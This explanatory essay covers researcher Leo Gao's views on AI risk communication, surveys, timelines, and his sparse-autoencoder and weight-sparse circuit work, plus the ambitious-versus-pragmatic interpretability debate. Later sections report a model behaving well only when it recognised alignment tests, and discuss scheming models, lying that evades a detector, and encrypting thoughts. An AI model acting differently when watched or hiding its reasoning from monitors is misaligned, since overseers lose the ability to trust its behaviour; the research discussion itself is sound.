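Gao once talked to a vegan campaigner at a stall to find out how it feels to be the target of advocacy. Gao was moderately sympathetic to veganism and open to persuasion. The campaigner knew far more about the subject and said that after thousands of these conversations he had an answer to nearly everything. Gao believed him, but this didn't make the argument more convincing. Gao had previously been the one with a reply to every objection, and the unconvinced listeners had later turned out to be right.

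The campaigner also put Gao off by interrupting, mentioning how many people he had converted, and using a soothing, therapist-like tone that Gao found patronising from a stranger. Gao admitted that this was one unusual conversation and that such methods might work better on other people, but thought the AI safety movement should want to attract independent thinkers, who would probably react the same way. When Gao remarked that even flat-earthers might be hard to refute without a lot of preparation, a reader replied that you only need one argument they can't answer.

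Gao has also said that people who warn about AI should accept that they sound like every earlier prophet of doom, and then explain why this case is different. Gao thinks it is a mistake to insist that listeners compare AI with a more intelligent species displacing a less intelligent one. One reader disagreed that a big claim needs extra evidence, and said the task is simply to describe reality accurately. Another pointed out that the people warning about AI are more credentialed than most earlier doomsayers. Gao's advice seems sound for a first conversation, since a listener with no time to study the matter can only judge by track records.

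Gao, an OpenAI employee, criticised the company in 2026 for publicly expressing solidarity with Anthropic and then signing a contract with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused terms that the department wanted for the use of Anthropic's models, and the government had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Gao argued that OpenAI's conduct was wrong even if its contract was no weaker on safety. Gao said that if the dispute had been about a chocolate bar that Anthropic wouldn't hand over, it would still have been a "huge dick move" to side with Anthropic in public and then supply the bar.

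Readers mostly argued about who had won. One thought OpenAI had outplayed Anthropic. Another doubted that Anthropic had any clearly better option once the threat was public, and a third said it could have negotiated earlier. Someone suggested dropping the disputed limits from the contract and enforcing them informally, but another reader replied that a customer who refuses to write a promise down probably won't keep it. Some thought Anthropic's reputation had improved. The readers didn't really address Gao's complaint, which was about bad faith.

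Gao has also proposed that it is wrong to shield people from the consequences of their own recklessness, and that safety researchers inside AI companies should therefore weigh the harm their work prevents against the recklessness it might allow to continue. Gao suggested a pledge for safety staff at these companies. A reader replied that such staff enable the companies regardless of what they sign, and should quit.

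### How many researchers know what AGI is?

In late 2024 Gao and some friends argued about how much of a bubble they lived in. Gao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. At the conference that December, Gao stopped people at random in the hall, asked whether they knew what the letters stood for, and had anyone who said yes give the answer. Of 38 people, 24 (63%) got it right. Of the rest, a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", one guessed "Amazon general intelligence", and most said no.

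So Gao had overestimated the ignorance, but not by much. Even a random sample of 38 people would leave a range of roughly 47% to 77%, and people walking through a hall are not a random sample. Gao left out two people who said yes but walked off before explaining. Including them would give 65% if both were right and 60% if both were wrong. Several others refused to answer.

One sceptical reader would have been surprised by anything below 95%, because OpenAI and DeepMind had published at NeurIPS for years and talked openly about AGI. This reader suspected that some people who said no knew the term but dismissed it as hype. Gao answered that those who said no had seemed confused rather than dismissive. Another reader said they might say no just to hear what came next. Others wondered whether language affected the answers. Gao thought researchers from other countries would know the English term,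 since nearly all the literature is in English, and offered to test this at the next conference.

Gao told the story again in *My hobby*, an essay on Substack that Gao also posted to LessWrong on 26 March 2026. It mentions a second NeurIPS survey, of 115 people in 2025, but doesn't give the result. Gao also asked 21 people at ICLR, another AI conference, in 2025 for their probability of doom from AI. The average was 18.7% and the median 10%.

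Gao had also paid an online polling service to survey Americans, with the answers weighted to match the census. The share who thought superhuman AI would ever be possible rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% about half a year later. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. About as many people worried about losing control of AI (57%) as about lost jobs and lower wages (56%). This surprised Gao, who had expected loss of control to seem too abstract.

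These figures need some caution because the service's terms prevented Gao from naming it, so nobody else can check the data, and because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. For example, 51% were in favour when Gao asked about a world where everyone could live well and work only on what they liked, but 38% were in favour of a version where the goods appeared by magic.

### Ten to fifteen years

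In late 2024 Gao gave a 40% chance that AI would someday go through a winter or some other slowdown, stressing that the number was "completely made up". Gao predicted that people would then go from expecting AGI in three years to expecting it in fifty, and that Gao's own estimate of 10 to 15 years (2034 to 2039) would become unfashionable. A slowdown would change that estimate only moderately, because Gao already expected both fast and slow periods along the way. In follow-up comments, Gao compared such a slowdown to the dot-com crash, from which Amazon and Google soon recovered, and said it might delay progress by only a few years, a view Gao had held for some time.

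The unreliability of AI tools was one reason Gao's timelines were longer than other people's. A system only has to work most of the time to produce impressive demonstrations, so demonstrations can improve much faster than dependable tools do.

Progress did not slow in 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Gao wrote that it now seemed "undeniable" that automation would play a huge role in all research. This doesn't refute the forecast, since Gao set no date for the slowdown and solving mathematical problems is not the same as doing every kind of intellectual work. But 10 to 15 years now looks long, and the argument about reliability is weaker now that agents repair Gao's own experiments.

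Gao has also made two bets that are easier to check. One is that on 16 February 2027 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will still have the equivalent of at least three full-time people working on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. The other is that on 1 January 2029 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be so automated that all but five people could go on holiday without slowing the company down.

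## 2024 to 2026: the case for fully understanding neural networks

In 2021 Gao hoped that large language models would contain concepts people could recognise, perhaps including human values. Using those concepts requires finding them first, and individual neurons are a poor place to look because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

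### A dictionary of 16 million features

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping patterns. It takes the list of numbers inside a language model at one layer and one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the model's activity, z lists the strength of each feature, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the strengths are 4.1, 0.3, 2.7 and 0.9, only 4.1 and 2.7 survive. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂.

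Most earlier autoencoders instead added a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the feature strengths. This makes active features rare, but it also makes them too weak. For a single feature with true strength a, training picks the strength z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is a − λ/2 instead of a. TopK, an idea from 2013, needs no penalty and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly.

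Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. In dictionaries this big, many features "die", meaning they stop activating. Up to 90% died in the team's tests without countermeasures, and a 34-million-feature dictionary from Anthropic had only 12 million live features. Gao's team reduced the share of dead features to 7%, partly by training dead features on the error the live ones left.

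The error followed a scaling law with a floor above zero, much like a language model's loss. The fit for GPT-4 implies that with 128 active features, making the dictionary ten times larger removes about 40% of the error above that floor. But about 18% of the variation in GPT-4's activity would remain unexplained however large the dictionary grew. The researchers suggested that some of the activity might be noise, or might have a structure that sparse features can't capture.

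To see how much the autoencoder's errors mattered, Gao and his colleagues ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activity. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. An older measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activity to zero, gives the same autoencoder 98.2%. Gao had criticised that measure in a forum comment, because setting the activity to zero damages a model so badly that even GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's performance.

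The features also have flaws. Many of those found in GPT-4 still responded to a mixture of things. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and Gao noted that at any given size some features are split too finely while others are too rare for the dictionary to include yet. Absorption is a worse problem for anyone who wants to rely on a feature. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Activating both on "short" uses two of the k features allowed to be active at once, so training tends to merge the S feature's information into the "short" feature. The S feature then doesn't activate on "short", and a researcher using it to find words beginning with S would miss that word. Researchers later found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

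### From sparse features to sparse circuits

Even a perfect dictionary would only list the features active at one layer, not explain how the model turns them into the next layer's features. Researchers had linked features into circuits, but one method needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Gao's next project therefore made the connections sparse.

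Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They tightened the limit gradually, until about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, and each neuron has only a few, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

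According to a listener's notes on a talk by Gao, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a problem with transcoders partly motivated the work. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, and Anthropic had used them to trace circuits in large models. Each transcoder only approximates its layer, and the errors compound from one layer to the next. A circuit made of the model's own weights avoids this approximation.

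To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel carrying information between parts of the network. They froze every other node at its average value over the training data, a test called mean ablation. The remaining nodes had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. At the same loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary "dense" models of similar ability.

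### How a model closes a quotation

A Python string has to close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In one sparse model, matching the closing quote to the opening one takes 12 nodes and 9 connections.

An early layer has one neuron that is positive on any opening quote, and another that is positive on an opening double quote and negative on an opening single quote. A later attention head uses both neurons. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from wherever the two match. Here the query is constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head copies its value from the opening quote. That value comes from the second neuron. If it is positive, the model predicts a double quote, and if it is negative, a single quote.

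Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second attention head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao's team saw that this should fail on long lists, since two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error. This is arguably more convincing than anything in the diagrams, because the team used the explanation to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for, and the prediction could easily have been wrong.

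Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The quotation circuit is also unusually clean, with 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's main components have 1,500, and the researchers thought that circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

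Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and run little faster when zeros are scattered through them. Gao's team could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and concluded that the method will never produce a frontier model or fully explain one.

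To connect the two kinds of model, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activity into the other's. Changing the quote type in the sparse model and carrying the change across made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had just four layers, so this is only an early sign that the approach could explain existing models.

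### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By then some researchers had given up on explaining whole networks. After interviewing Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025, Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, described what Nanda's team would do instead. The team would choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and judge its progress by proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on today's models, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

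Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 improving them, measuring success by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but later decided that nobody knew what a given error meant. Gao and colleagues had pointed out the same problem: an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature could reconstruct everything without explaining anything. DeepMind's practical tests had mixed results. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and mostly they didn't. The features were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

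*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described an example from Anthropic in which researchers did not need to understand the whole model to learn that a test result was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference to make it less aware of being tested, after which it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The edit might have introduced some bad behaviour of its own, which Google DeepMind thought unlikely but important to check.

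DeepMind called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and wanted to judge it by the same practical results as everything else. It did not say that ambitious work should stop.

### Gao's defence

Gao replied within days with a LessWrong post on 5 December 2025. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and says that reports of the field's death "have been greatly exaggerated".

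One of Gao's arguments for fully understanding networks is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing messages as the program runs, but each message reveals little, and together they can mislead. With a debugger, the programmer sees the program's actual state and often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects this difference to matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it is aligned or because it is scheming, and give the same answers either way.

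The other argument is that understanding should remain useful beyond today's models. Gao expects AGI to look very different from them, and compares many alignment methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and whoever made it won't know why. Gao gave a more specific version of the argument in an earlier forum comment. If researchers found that a model mostly looked up similar past examples, that would explain why current alignment methods work. If they then found that a later system did something much more complicated, they would have a warning that those methods might fail.

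DeepMind disagrees with much of this premise. It thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, and it gives extra weight to work that produces useful results within two to five years. Gao expects AGI later, which strengthens the case for slow research. The rapid progress of 2026 supports DeepMind's view on timing, but it also makes it more likely that AI will do much of the labour that full understanding requires.

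Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback, and proposes two families of tests. For features, researchers write an explanation of when each one activates, use it to predict the feature's activity, and run the model with the predictions in place of the real activity. This is stricter than a common test that mostly checks whether the explanation covers the cases where the feature is active. For example, one feature responded to "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored well on the common test. Run inside the model, that explanation would also switch the feature on for other uses of "stop". The 2024 paper had tried the stricter test on GPT-2 with simple word patterns as explanations, and these explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring tokens would.

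Gao's standard for circuits is causal scrubbing. It requires that any node outside the circuit can take the value it had on some unrelated text without harming the result, and that values with the same claimed meaning are interchangeable. Mean ablation, which uses a node's average value instead, is easier to pass because an average is steadier than a random value. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and Gao wrote in December that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone can devise.

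Researchers can't use a test that every method fails to judge which of two methods is better. In practice they get feedback from easier tests, which the field would have to make harder as methods improve. Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a result on a harder test may look no more impressive than an older result on an easier one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

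As evidence of progress, Gao compares the sparse circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which explains why GPT-2 continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The 2022 circuit uses more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves out the layers between them. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, their circuits came from models built to be interpretable and trained on Python, while the older one came from an existing model of general English. Gao concedes this in a footnote and guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. The bridges provide limited support for that guess so far.

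The next milestone would be an "interpretable GPT-1", a model that people could fully understand and that is about as capable as OpenAI's original GPT from 2018. Gao thinks studying it would reveal recurring patterns that would make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build. A method too expensive for frontier models could therefore still be a step towards understanding them. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt.

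### Can anyone understand all of it?

The leading comment on the post asked what "fully understand" means. If it means that a person can answer any question about an AI system, the commenter thought it unattainable, because the system has absorbed more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Even if the person only had to answer one question at a time, given long enough, they could not be certain of an answer without checking all that detail for anything that overturns it.

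The commenter had also become less hopeful about explanations that are very reliable but incomplete. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model is producing. If such explanations were the real goal, the commenter saw no reason to call that goal ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

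This is a good objection to the word "fully", but the weaker goal still seems distinct from DeepMind's because it has a different test. A pragmatic explanation succeeds if it helps with a task, as the edit to Claude did, while Gao's has to replace the model without performing worse. Causal scrubbing also partly answers the worry about hidden structure, because researchers can scramble everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour persists, even if they don't understand what they scrambled. But this only works for the inputs they test. A scheming model might behave differently on one rare input, which is the case Gao most wants to catch.

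Gao didn't address the objection in the thread. He added only that the post was his personal opinion and might not reflect the views of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that pragmatic tools encourage concealment. Suppose developers have a lie detector and train a model until the detector stops flagging it. They may get an honest model, or one that lies in ways the detector misses. This is overoptimisation again, with the detector as the proxy. The commenter thought deeper understanding would let developers find and fix the cause of the lying, and might be harder to evade. Another reader suggested that an AI could encrypt its thoughts so that a simple detector would find nothing. Neither offered evidence that a circuit-level explanation would stay reliable under the same training pressure, and nobody has tested this on a model capable of hiding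 anything.

DeepMind's post also drew objections. One reader argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress is incremental. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* grants that pure interpretability is slow and uncertain, and hard to argue for when time is short, but calls the alternative of judging it by a chosen downstream measure "quietly broken". The bracket circuit suggests that the two camps are closer than this dispute implies. DeepMind counts handcrafted inputs that fool a model as a valid test of understanding, and Gao's team had already passed such a test with the circuit.

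### Follow-ups in 2026

One gap Gao had named in the circuits work was that a neuron or connection picked at random from a sparse model is usually much harder to understand than one from the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined this by looking for explanations of single weights. It covered the coding model that Gao's team had released, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the study's checks, far more than in the dense models.

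The study also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which inflates the overall share of weights explained. In a model where 999 weights in a thousand are zero, 99.9% count as explained without any analysis. The important result is the one for the nonzero weights, and it is encouraging for Gao because it doesn't depend on choosing an easy task first. But explaining weights one by one is still far from explaining what millions of them do together.

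Other researchers are trying to get sparse circuits without training a new model. Gao's post had recommended methods that split a network's weights into simpler components, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) continued this work. If such methods work on ordinary models, they would remove the largest limitation of Gao's approach, which so far explains only models built for this research.
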